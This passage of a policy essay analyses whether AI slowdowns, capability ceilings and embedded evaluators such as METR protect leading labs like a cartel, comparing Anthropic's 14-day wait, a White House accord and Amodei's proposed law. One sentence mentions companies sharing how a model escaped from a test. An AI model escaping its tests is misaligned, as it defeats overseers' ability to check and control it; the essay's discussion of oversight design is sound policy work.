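### Whether a slowdown protects the leader

Critics object that a freeze protects whoever is ahead. This is true of some limits but not others. In an invented example, a leading company's model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a follower's scores 90. Both gain 10 points a month, so the follower is a month behind. Three limits affect the race differently:

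- If the law forbids both companies to train anything better, the leader keeps its 10-point lead until the law changes.
- If the law halves both companies' speed, the follower needs two months instead of one to reach the leader's present score. The lead in points is the same, but it lasts twice as long.
- If the law forbids any model above 110 until safety improves, the leader gets there in one month and the follower in two. The leader then has to wait, and its lead disappears.

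The cartel objection is right about a freeze and about a general slowdown, but a ceiling on capability hurts the leader most. Altman and Brockman propose a ceiling of this kind, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Amodei also wants the government to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race, and if so, Amodei is asking for a rule that could let competitors catch up. But a ceiling would protect Anthropic if only Anthropic could pass the safety test for going above it.

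Amodei's rule would impose a waiting period on a model with "significantly greater capabilities", but its effect depends on what the model is compared with. If the comparison is with the best model in the industry, the leader is mostly the one that has to wait. If it is with the same company's previous model, followers have to wait as well, and the leader keeps more of its advantage.

Supporters of a joint limit reply that a company that slows down alone gets punished for it. Amodei thinks 60 days is the right minimum for everyone, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself. The Straits Times sees this as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The common-constraint game predicts this gap, since a careful company will do more if its competitors must do the same. Lawfare quotes a leading developer saying it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do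 so too. But a company with no intention of slowing down could safely make the same offer if it expected someone else to refuse.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the waiting period, so investors did not obviously punish the company. They might have welcomed careful management, or expected other companies to join the slowdown and make it profitable. The rise may also have had nothing to do with the announcement, so one morning's trading is poor evidence for either explanation.

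Chinese developers are a problem for both a cartel and a safety pact, because a developer outside the agreement could take the cartel's customers or build the dangerous model first. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an international deal. A purely American limit could still be useful, but only for about as long as that lead lasts.

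### Who pays the evaluators

No company can trust a joint limit unless somebody checks that the others obey it, and Amodei's plan has the embedded evaluators do the checking. Anthropic has begun with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them there and banks face large fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the AI companies or their investors pay evaluators that much, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy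 company collapsed in 2001. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

Amodei's November proposals address part of this. He wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would stop a company from removing them when they became inconvenient. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, which is stricter than Anthropic's October draft, under which evaluators could certify themselves. But requiring companies to admit evaluators does not settle who pays their salaries.

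METR's record at Anthropic does not settle whether it is independent either. In November it reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This finding supports Amodei's case for slowing down, but it also gives investors evidence that Anthropic's research is going well, so METR did not have to defy the company to publish it. A report that made Anthropic give up a major release would be better evidence of independence.

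Evaluators could also help a cartel. Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels tend to break down because members secretly cheat, and last longer when cheating is easy to detect. Evaluators inside each company would expose cheating if they told competitors how fast the company was developing AI. Evaluators should therefore report to a public agency, and competitors should learn only whether a company has complied, not its training schedule or computing budget.

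### Telling a safety limit from a cartel

The motives of the people who propose a limit will probably stay in dispute, but its design is easier to examine. The three arrangements of late 2026 differ in important ways:

| | Anthropic's own wait | White House accord | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | Anthropic | The companies, with the White House | Congress and an agency |
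| What it restricts | Research with a new model, for 14 days | Nothing to do with pace | Research with a new model, for 60 to 90 days at first |
| Who has to comply | Anthropic | Six signatories, voluntarily | Every frontier developer |
| Who can change it | Anthropic | The signatories | Congress, or an agency that wants a longer wait |

A limit set by a public body is safer than one set by the companies, because officials have to defend it to people who do not share the profits. This only partly answers the cartel objection, since the airlines Stigler described also got their protection from a public body. But when an agency publishes its reasons, customers and small developers can challenge them, which they cannot do when companies agree on a limit in private.

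The companies have no safety reason to discuss prices, customers or the dates of product launches, but they may need to tell one another how a model escaped from a test or which safeguard failed. If an agreement limited what they sold as well as what they used in research, they would have to explain why the sales themselves were dangerous. They might sometimes be, as with a model that could help a customer build a weapon.

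Whether the limit binds companies that are behind is harder to interpret. A safety limit has to cover any company that is about to build a dangerous model, however small its sales. But it doesn't need to hold back companies whose models are still well below the dangerous level, which are the ones a cartel would most like to stop. Followers can catch up under a limit that starts at a fixed level of capability, but not under one that slows every company from wherever it stands.

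It also matters who can lift the limit. A safety limit should loosen when the evidence improves, for instance when evaluators find that a safeguard works, and tighten when the evidence worsens. If the companies decide, they can keep the limit only as long as it is profitable. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise any of its proposals that become inconvenient. Anthropic's 14-day wait is open to that suspicion because the company can end the experiment whenever it likes, whereas it would need Congress to agree to end a limit set by Amodei's proposed law.
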